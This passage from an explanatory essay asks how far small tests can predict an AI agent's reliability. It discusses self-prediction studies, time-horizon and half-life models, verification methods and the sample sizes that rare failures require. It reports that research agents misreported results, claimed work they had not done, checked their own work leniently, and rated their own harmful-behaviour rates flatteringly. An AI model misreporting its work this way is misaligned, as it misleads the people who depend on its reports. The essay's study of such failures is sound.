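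The bookkeeper can apply the idea without software by listing, for each new kind of document, what it requires that the tested invoices didn't, such as converting currencies, reading handwriting or knowing the tax rules for meals. The earlier test is better evidence about documents that add nothing to the list than about those that do. Anything on the list is a good subject for the next spot check.

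### Asking the system before it starts

The easiest method is to ask the agent whether it can do the job. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try the tasks. Every model was overconfident on average, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do (AUROC above 0.5).

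Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their own success, except in Anthropic's Claude family, where overconfidence fell as the models became more capable. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for this experiment because a model that reasons at length could solve the whole task before predicting whether it would succeed.

They also tested what happens when failure costs money. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for one programming task, and could see its previous results as it went. It could decline an offer, or accept and then gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of completing, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it would complete would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

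By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many offers and roughly broke even. The models' choices were sensible given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. Even models that became more cautious were only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Telling an agent about its past failures may therefore make it turn down more work without making it much better at choosing.

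In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked the same basic question about newer models and longer tasks, which involved typing commands to set up software, repair code or process data. They tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download, and two models small enough to run on a personal computer.

| | TBLite, predicted success | TBLite, actual success | Terminal-Bench 2.1, predicted success | Terminal-Bench 2.1, actual success |
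|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

On the easier set, TBLite, the models' success rates differ by 31 percentage points but their predictions differ by only 9, so asking the models how well they will do would help very little in choosing between them. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

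Suvarna and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where lower is better. On TBLite it was 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and between 0.30 and 0.40 for the small models. Predicting 50% every time would score no worse than 0.25, which is better than any of the small models did.

### Does the system know anything special about itself?

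A model that correctly predicts its own results may only be using general knowledge about what AI systems find hard. To distinguish this from self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models the same questions about themselves and about "capable AI agents in general". They then compared the answers with how 12 model versions behaved in nine evaluations. Most of these covered conduct, such as lying under pressure or giving in when a user objects to a correct answer, but one measured capability across different subjects.

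The results below are correlations between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in line with each other, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability only |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
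| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves (average) | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results (average) | 0.53 | 0.83 |

A model given only a description predicted almost nothing about itself. Its predictions improved when it saw the actual questions, but they were about as accurate when it was asked about AI agents in general instead of itself. This probably explains much of the better-than-chance sorting that Barkan and colleagues found, since their models also saw the actual tasks. The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers, with reported rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower than for AI agents in general.

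Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in the capability results was specific to one model, because all the models tended to find the same subjects hard. Even a model that knew its own peculiarities perfectly would therefore have had little chance to show it. Models had more opportunity to show self-knowledge in the evaluations where they behaved very differently from one another, but they didn't show much of it there either.

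The last row is probably the most useful to a user. Other models' results on a subject were the best predictor of how a model would do on it. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's score on a table explained about half of the variation in the Llama model's scores. They also found that the spread of a model's actual predictions was a more reliable predictor than the model's rating of its own skill at the task, even when nobody knew the right answers. The spread can reveal, for example, a common failure in which the model gives nearly the same prediction for every row.

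The bookkeeper can use both findings. They can ask another firm how a different agent did on expense claims, instead of asking their own agent whether it can handle them. They can also run their agent on 30 unchecked claims. If it gives all 30 the same verdict, it may not be reading them.

### The system's account of its own work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their chances of success better once they have started work. They asked ten models for a new estimate after every action on 500 longer programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reason at length were no better at judging their chances than the others.

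Small models were also poor at recognising successful attempts. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and asked each model to pick the one most likely to have succeeded. Picking at random would have found a successful attempt 42% of the time, and perfect judgement would have found one 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B found one 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 65%. On one task in the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was.

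The problem gets worse when the result is a long report. Lee, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere gave nine AI agents 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing (*Into the Unknown*, 2026). Most came from scientists at American national laboratories, who each proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and set the conditions a good one would have to meet. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times if the work was unfinished.

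None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the check on whether they described the work truthfully. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

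The check was strict, since a single broken condition failed a paper. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published verdicts and found about 18 conditions per paper, with about a fifth of all conditions failing. Some of the failures were fairly small, such as claiming ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine. Conditions meant to catch outright cheating, such as typing in a result instead of calculating it, almost never failed.

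Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 53 unsupported results they found, 47 appeared in the agent's files as something else. One paper reported 1.57 as a measure of extra computing work, but the figure in the files was a time of 1.57 seconds. Others gave one run's result as the average of three. The other six numbers had no source in the files, though an agent might have calculated them and not saved the result. After adjusting for how they picked the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers appear in the files as something else.

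The exact pass rate depends on the judge. GPT-6 Astra was both the original judge and the most successful agent. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on truthfulness, while the original judge passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open models last, but nobody has settled which judge was right about the disputed papers. Scientists who read some of the papers agreed with the original judge on all 41 points they raised about whether a paper had met its goal, but they didn't repeat the truthfulness check.

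Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments off its schedule. It then wrote a program to check that everything was finished, but the program used the same schedule and reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Because every paper fell short, Lee and colleagues had no successful runs for comparison and couldn't tell from the records how much of the failure came from lenient checking.

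Checking a few headline numbers may not be enough to catch these errors. The original judge, which checked only two or three number-related conditions per paper, rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as truthful as GPT-5.6 Sol. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to match every number to its source, and it confirmed 63% of Sol's numbers but only 14% of Opus 5.5's. They treat this as a lead to follow up, because most of the numbers the program couldn't confirm were also correct. When it did confirm a number, it was right in 78 of 85 cases.

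Searching the files for a number is even less useful, because in their samples that test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The bookkeeper should instead ask the agent to give the document and line behind each figure in its monthly summary, then look up a random selection. To find out whether the agent processed every invoice, the bookkeeper should count the files in the inbox, because any invoices the agent missed may also be missing from its list.

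## When does success on small cases carry over to larger ones?

Suppose the agent has matched invoices well for a month, and the firm now wants it to close the books. It would have to post the entries, compare them with the bank statement, correct the differences and prepare the accounts. Each stage uses the results of the one before, and nobody has tested the agent on a task that long. How well its success on single invoices predicts its success on the whole job depends on how mistakes build up and whether anyone can check the finished accounts.

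### Tasks with many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and every step has to succeed, its chance of finishing the task falls below one half once the task reaches 69 steps, according to a calculation in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

The same agent could handle 400 separate invoices with about four mistakes, because an error on one doesn't affect the others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Closing the books is a long task in METR's sense, because a wrong opening balance makes everything after it wrong.

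METR measures how long a task an agent can handle by its time horizon, a metric Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the agent takes, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

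Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, offers a simple explanation of these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He supposes that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, whatever has happened so far. Let h be the 50% horizon. A task of length 2h is then two stretches of length h, each with a 50% chance of success, so the agent completes it 25% of the time. It completes a task of length 3h 12.5% of the time. For any length t,

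chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 90% becomes 81%. To find the longest task that an agent can complete at some other success rate p, set the formula equal to p and solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

| Required success rate | Horizon compared with the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 4 h 49 min |
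|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 93 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 44 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 25 seconds |

If the model is right, an agent that can do half of all five-hour tasks is fit to work unsupervised only on jobs that take a few minutes.

### How well the half-life model fits

The half-life model fits some of METR's measurements well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes under the half-life model. METR measured 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

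The half-life model does much worse on Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original tasks, Claude had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Uncertainty about the 50% horizon doesn't easily explain the gap. Under the half-life model, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes implies a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, which is below the 95% interval for the 50% horizon. That interval starts at 110 minutes, according to the figures METR (2026) published when it moved to a larger set of tasks.

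Part of the gap may come from how METR fitted its curves. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake that had flattened all of them and so lowered the 80% horizons. A few failures on very short tasks also flatten the whole curve, because METR's formula predicts almost certain success on those tasks.

METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by recalculating its time horizons as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours for a half-life of 9 hours, so the altered data fit it fairly well. The real data fit it much less well, because the model predicts almost four hours for a half-life of 12 hours, and the 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes even after METR's correction.

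The agent's failures on easy tasks are real, even though METR treats them as a distortion. For someone who relies on the agent for ten-minute jobs, they matter more than where the curve crosses 50%.

None of these figures is close to a 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR also says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

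### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

The half-life model assumes constant risk, but the risk might also change as the agent works. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machines fail. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the risk of failure is constant. When k is above 1, the risk rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. When k is below 1, the risk falls, so an agent that has got through the early stages will probably finish. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with recent ones mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. For people, k was about 0.37.

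This persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). If the risk falls instead, the agent will succeed more often than constant risk predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, and less often on shorter ones.

| Task length | Success with constant risk (k = 1) | Success with falling risk (k = 0.6) |
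|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% |
| Half of it | 71% | 63% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% |
| Four times as long | 6% | 20% |

The difference from constant risk is largest when the required success rate is very high. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes has a 99% horizon of about 15 seconds, compared with 4 minutes under constant risk. Hamilton's curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven of the 14 models. Yet Ord reports that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, so he calls the 99% horizon deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart at failure rates around 0.01%.

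Experiments that follow agents step by step seem to show that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, so success on a short task may not carry over to a longer one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at its hundredth turn. Because the researchers chose the errors, a harder task can't explain the drop. Larger models were no less affected, though this result is for models that don't reason at length before answering.

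In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date. A constant risk of error per step described the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of the long tasks to 44% in the last third, and Mittal concludes that risk rises. A simpler explanation may be that errors carry forward. If one wrong balance makes all later balances wrong, average accuracy will decline even when an agent that has made no errors so far is no more likely to make one at step 30 than at step 3.

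Short tests can be misleading, as one of Mittal's tasks shows. The model had to follow a hidden chain by looking up each link in turn. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, succeeded every time with two or four links and 87% of the time with eight. If 16 links were only as hard as two runs of eight, it should have succeeded about 75% of the time, but it succeeded 13% of the time. All the scores are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 attempts. The models are also mostly small or old, so the drop is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from short tests, but it doesn't show how well current agents would do.

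These findings could both be right, because METR's curves combine tasks of very different difficulty. Of the tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third and never on another third. Mixing easy and hard tasks can make constant risk look like falling risk, as Ord noted in a footnote to his original paper.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and 8 hours on easy ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. It succeeds on 73% of the half-hour tasks. Extrapolating from that result with a single constant risk of failure gives 28% for two-hour tasks and 8% for four-hour tasks, but the agent gets 45% and 36%. At those lengths it fails almost all the hard tasks, so nearly all its successes come from easy ones. Its overall success rate therefore falls more slowly than predicted, even though the risk stays constant within each task.

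Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that a horizon curve that looks like falling risk could also come from tasks in which the risk is constant or even rising, as long as the tasks differ enough in difficulty. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

Repeated runs of each task can help by showing whether the same tasks keep failing. Zhao uses pass^2, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed. Two runs together face twice the risk of one. If risk is constant, one run of a task twice as long also faces twice the risk, so pass^2 for one-hour tasks should equal the single-run success rate for two-hour tasks. In the example of easy and hard tasks, both are 45%. If risk rises within a task, the risk doubles before the length does, and if risk falls, the length has to more than double. In general, the length has to grow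 by a factor of 2^(1/k), which lets the tester calculate k.

When Zhao applied this to METR's records, no model showed clear evidence of falling risk. On the original tasks, the results pointed to rising risk for all five leading models. On METR's newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Nine of ten leading models showed rising risk when all tasks were included, but none did when only the tasks on which METR had timed people were included.

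The method assumes that repeated runs are independent and that longer tasks are not also harder per minute, and METR's data can't confirm either assumption. The apparent rise in risk may mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao's paper is also a recent preprint by one author, who used AI tools for much of the mathematics and code. Whether the risk rises or falls is therefore still unsettled. Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each.

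The bookkeeper can try a version of this by having the agent process one week of last year's books, then a fortnight, then a month. If the agent gets 90% of weeks entirely right and the risk of error is constant, it should get 81% of fortnights and 66% of months entirely right. The number of trials is again the limit. Reliably telling 81% from 70% takes about 90 fortnights, and last year has only 26 separate ones.

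How well the agent recovers from mistakes may matter more than how often it makes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a mathematical model in which an error first contaminates the work and only later ruins it. In that model, success on long tasks depends mainly on how quickly somebody detects and repairs the contamination. For the firm, this means comparing the books with the bank balance daily instead of monthly.

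### Checking a large result directly

Some tasks need no extrapolation, because checking a large result takes far less work than producing it. The standard example is multiplying two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications and gives a million entries. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the answer with much less computation.

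Suppose a program has multiplied A by B and claims that the product is C.

1. Pick a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two final lists differ, C is wrong. If they match, repeat with a new r.

Multiplying a table by a list takes about a million operations, so a round takes about three million.

A correct C always passes, and a wrong C passes any given round with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the true product minus C has at least one nonzero entry, d. The check misses the error in d's row only if that row multiplied by r is zero. If every other digit of r is held fixed, changing the digit that multiplies d from 0 to 1 changes the total by d. The total therefore can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two equally likely values exposes the error.

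Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program's answer, C, has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), multiplying r by B and then by A gives (41, 93), while multiplying it by C gives (41, 94), so the check catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the check misses it.

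Each round uses fresh random digits, so a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 rounds. Those rounds take about 60 million operations, or 6% of the work of multiplying the tables. That share shrinks as the tables grow, falling to 0.6% for tables ten times as wide and as tall. Recalculating 20 randomly chosen entries would be a much weaker check. If one entry in a million were wrong, it would find the error about once in 50,000 attempts.

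Bookkeepers use a similar check when they compare the total of a batch of invoices with the total of the entries. This resembles a round in which every digit of r is 1. It catches any single wrong amount but always misses two errors that cancel out. Freivalds' method chooses the digits at random, so each round has at least a one-in-two chance of catching any given pattern of errors.

### Correcting a program that is usually right

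Freivalds' method checks one answer at a time. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to test a whole program without an answer key, and how to get correct answers from a program that is sometimes wrong.

Suppose a program f should multiply any whole number by 37 and keep the last three digits. The correct function is linear, meaning that f(x) + f(y) equals f(x + y) if all sums keep only their last three digits. The tester picks x and y at random and checks whether the program's answers obey this rule. For 412 and 839, a correct program gives 244 and 043, which add up to 287. The inputs add up to 1,251, which becomes 251, and the program gives 287 for that too.

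Passing many such tests limits how often the program can be wrong. If it fails on a share δ of all pairs, and δ is below 2/9, then it agrees with some linear function on all but at most a share 2δ of its inputs. By the formula for unbroken successes, 119 passes in a row give 95% confidence that δ is at most 2.5%, and so that the program is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. The number of tests needed is the same for three-digit inputs as for 300-digit ones.

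The limit of 2/9 matters because a program can fail only about two tests in nine and still give wrong answers for two-thirds of its inputs. This happens when a program that should return its input unchanged instead rounds it to the nearest multiple of 3.

The input the user needs might still be among the 5% that the program gets wrong. Suppose the program always gives the wrong answer for 500. The user can pick a random number r, ask for f(500 + r) and f(r), and subtract the second from the first. With r = 268, the program gives 416 for 768 and 916 for 268. The difference is −500, which becomes 500 in three-digit arithmetic. This is correct because 37 × 500 = 18,500, whose last three digits are 500.

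This works because 768 and 268 are each random inputs, even though 500 isn't. The program has at most a 5% chance of failing on each, so the difference is right at least 90% of the time. Repeating this with 15 different values of r and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error to at most about 3 in 100,000. That bound holds for every input, including those on which the program always fails.

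The linearity test can't distinguish a program that multiplies by 37 from one that multiplies by 38, since both are linear. So the user also has to check one value, such as f(1) = 37, using the same correction.

Both methods need a task with an exact mathematical rule that the tester knows. They also need exact arithmetic, because even a tiny rounding error would look like a failure. Whoever runs the check has to do its simpler calculations correctly.

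Freivalds' check works for any program that produces C, even a dishonest one, as long as the program commits to C before the tester draws r. The method of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld requires more of the program, which must give the same answer to the same input regardless of what the tester asked before. Many AI agents don't do that.

Invoices have no comparable structure. The bookkeeper can't add two invoices and predict the verdict on the sum, or replace a smudged foreign invoice with two random ordinary ones. Asking the agent the same question 15 times and taking the most common verdict is not a substitute for self-correction, because the agent may misread the smudge every time.

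### Google's quantum experiment

Sometimes a large result is too hard to check, and researchers have to infer its quality from smaller or simpler ones. Google did this in 2019 with Sycamore, a quantum processor with 53 working qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits). The chip ran random sequences of operations, called circuits, and produced a string of 53 zeros and ones on each run. Google reported that Sycamore produced a million strings from one circuit in about 200 seconds, and estimated that the best supercomputer of the time would need about 10,000 years for the same task.

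No single string is right or wrong, but a given circuit makes some strings more likely than others. To score the chip, the researchers used an ordinary computer to calculate how likely each observed string would be on a perfect chip, and then averaged:

F = 2^53 × (average ideal probability) − 1

F estimates the chip's fidelity, roughly the share of runs that finish without an error. A chip that printed random digits would score 0 and a perfect one about 1. But calculating F requires the ideal probabilities, which come from simulating the circuit, and nobody could do that for the hardest circuits at the time.

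The researchers therefore combined several kinds of evidence. They measured the error rates of individual operations, about 0.16% for those on one qubit, 0.62% for those on two, and 3.8% for reading out a qubit. The largest circuits contained 1,113 one-qubit operations, 430 two-qubit operations and 53 readouts. If errors are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.9984^1113 × 0.9938^430 × 0.962^53 ≈ 0.15%

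The team's own calculation gave about 0.2%. The reasoning is the same as in the half-life model, but the researchers could test it over a wide range of sizes.

They did so partly with simplified circuits. In some, they removed the operations connecting two halves of the chip, so a computer could simulate each half separately. In others, they removed only a few of these operations. They also ran complete circuits with the operations arranged to make simulation easier. Where they could simulate the complete circuits, the simplified versions scored similarly, and both sets of scores matched the prediction from the error rates.

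The team could score only the simplified versions of the hardest circuits. These gave a fidelity of 0.224%, based on 30 million strings. The team inferred that the complete circuits had a similar fidelity, and published the strings so that others could check them later.

Researchers at IBM disputed the estimate of 10,000 years the same month. They argued that a supercomputer could do the calculation in two and a half days by storing more of it on disk, though they didn't run it. Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang later reported producing a million strings in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors, with a somewhat higher fidelity than Google's chip.

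In 2022 Yong Liu and colleagues in China checked three million of Google's own strings from the complete circuits. They calculated the strings' ideal probabilities in 8.5 days on a Sunway supercomputer and found a fidelity of 0.191%. This agrees well with Google's figure of 0.224%, since chance alone typically shifts a result from that many strings by about 0.06 percentage points. The mathematician Gil Kalai and colleagues have raised other doubts about Google's data, partly because a simple formula predicted the results more accurately than they thought plausible.

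The extrapolation about the chip therefore held up much better than the one about ordinary computers. For the chip, the researchers had a rule with a physical basis, and they had tested it at many sizes. The 10,000-year estimate for ordinary computers depended on the best simulation methods known in 2019, and there is no rule for how much such methods can improve.

### What to ask before extrapolating

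Before relying on small cases as evidence about a large one, a user can ask whether a known rule connects them. There should be a reason why the rule holds, and it should already have predicted results at several sizes. Without such a rule, the user can instead check each large output, provided the check is practical to do every time.

The firm doesn't have a good rule for predicting whether an agent that handles single invoices well can also close the books. The half-life model gives a rough starting estimate, but it was wrong by a factor of more than three for Claude Opus 4.5. Checking the agent's work is more promising. The closing balance has to match the bank's, debits have to equal credits, and the amounts owed to suppliers should match the suppliers' own statements. An agent that fails any of these checks has made a mistake, however well it did on single invoices.

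These checks still miss some errors, such as a repair recorded as new equipment, which changes the profit but leaves the accounts balanced. A person would have to review those entries or a random sample of them. If the firm wanted the agent's advice on whether to buy a competitor, it would have no rule or check to rely on, and it could learn almost nothing about the quality of that advice from a month of correctly matched invoices.

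## Can a small test show that serious failures are rare enough?

Whether a test is large enough depends on what the user plans to do with the system. Even a test with no failures can't rule out some failure rate above zero. Multiplying that rate by the number of uses and the harm from each failure gives the total harm the user may be accepting.

Suppose two AI systems each complete 300 trials without a serious mistake. By the rule of three, either could still make one 1% of the time. A firm wants to use the first to draft 2,000 emails a year, and somebody will read each draft before sending it. A hospital wants to use the second to set 2,000 drug doses a year, and nurses will give whatever dose it sets.

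| | Drafting emails | Setting doses |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year at a 1% rate | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of one failure | $4 (a few minutes' rewriting) | $500,000 (serious harm to a patient) |
| Possible loss a year | $80 | $10 million |

The 300 trials are more than enough for the emails but far too few for the doses. The losses above are worst cases. With the flat prior described earlier, the average failure rate after 300 clean trials is 1 in 302, which gives expected losses of about $26 for the emails and $3.3 million for the doses. The hospital still shouldn't use the system. If the hospital would accept one serious error in ten years, it needs a failure rate below 1 in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 clean trials to show.

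### Very low failure rates

Even a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials at 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

To show with 95% confidence that serious failures affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 doses, a test needs about 30,000 doses with no failures. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to check each dose, the test takes more than a year of full-time work. If one dose fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

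Some requirements are much stricter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the usual rule for civil aircraft, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The rule is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

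Finding and fixing faults doesn't let a small test show that serious failures are rare enough. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to first reveal the faults that cause frequent failures, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each repair helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and then the earlier clean results no longer apply.

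### Even odds for the next n

There is a simple way to see how little a clean record says about a much longer future. Suppose a tester starts from the flat prior again. If p is the failure rate, the chance of n clean trials, averaged over all possible rates, is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of 2n clean trials is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a system with n clean trials behind it will get through another n:

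(n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1) ≈ 1/2

After 300 trials without a failure, the chance that the next 300 also have none is 50.1%. The chance that the hospital gives its first 2,000 doses without a failure is 301 ÷ 2,301, or 13%.

Littlewood and Strigini derived this result for software that runs continuously, using a slightly different prior to represent ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). Software that has run for a thousand hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, but only a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. A much more optimistic estimate would have to come mostly from the prior.

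### How far a car has to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time the report was published.

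That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths at all. If the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. That would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has now driven almost as far as the first calculation requires. The mileages it publishes for its five cities total about 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But the record isn't free of deaths. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road, and died after another driver hit him and fled.

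Waymo's car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes people who died because of someone else's mistake. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and any further deaths would raise it again. Cars with the national average death rate would have at most one death in 271 million miles about 21% of the time.

The evidence about less severe crashes is much stronger, because human drivers have enough of them to compare. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, separately analyzed about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's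 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that the institute could do this only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

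A low rate of serious crashes makes a low death rate likely, provided the cars' serious crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers. But Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped, while the national death rate covers every kind of road. Their crash rate therefore doesn't show how they would do on other roads.

The figure of 275 million miles is also based on the assumption that neither the car nor its use changes during the test, but Waymo has updated its software and added cities. Lorenzo Strigini states this assumption explicitly in an exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He still thinks Kalra and Paddock are right about how long the test would take if mileage is the only evidence.

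### Using only the beliefs you can defend

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayes' rule lets them use that knowledge. But the rule needs a complete prior, and few people can honestly say how likely they think every possible failure rate is. An assessor can fill in the missing details by choosing a convenient curve, but that choice can strongly affect the answer. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give three beta distributions that all have an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Before any testing, the probability that the true rate is no higher than that ranges from 60% to 83% across the three.

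Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this choice. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that these cars are 100 times safer than human drivers." Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim.

For a clean test, the worst prior is easy to describe. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε, and let b be the rate that the system has to beat. The worst prior assumes that a good system only just meets the goal, so its rate is exactly ε. It assumes that any other system is only slightly worse than b, which makes it as likely as possible to pass by luck. After n clean trials, the confidence that the system beats b is at least

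θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

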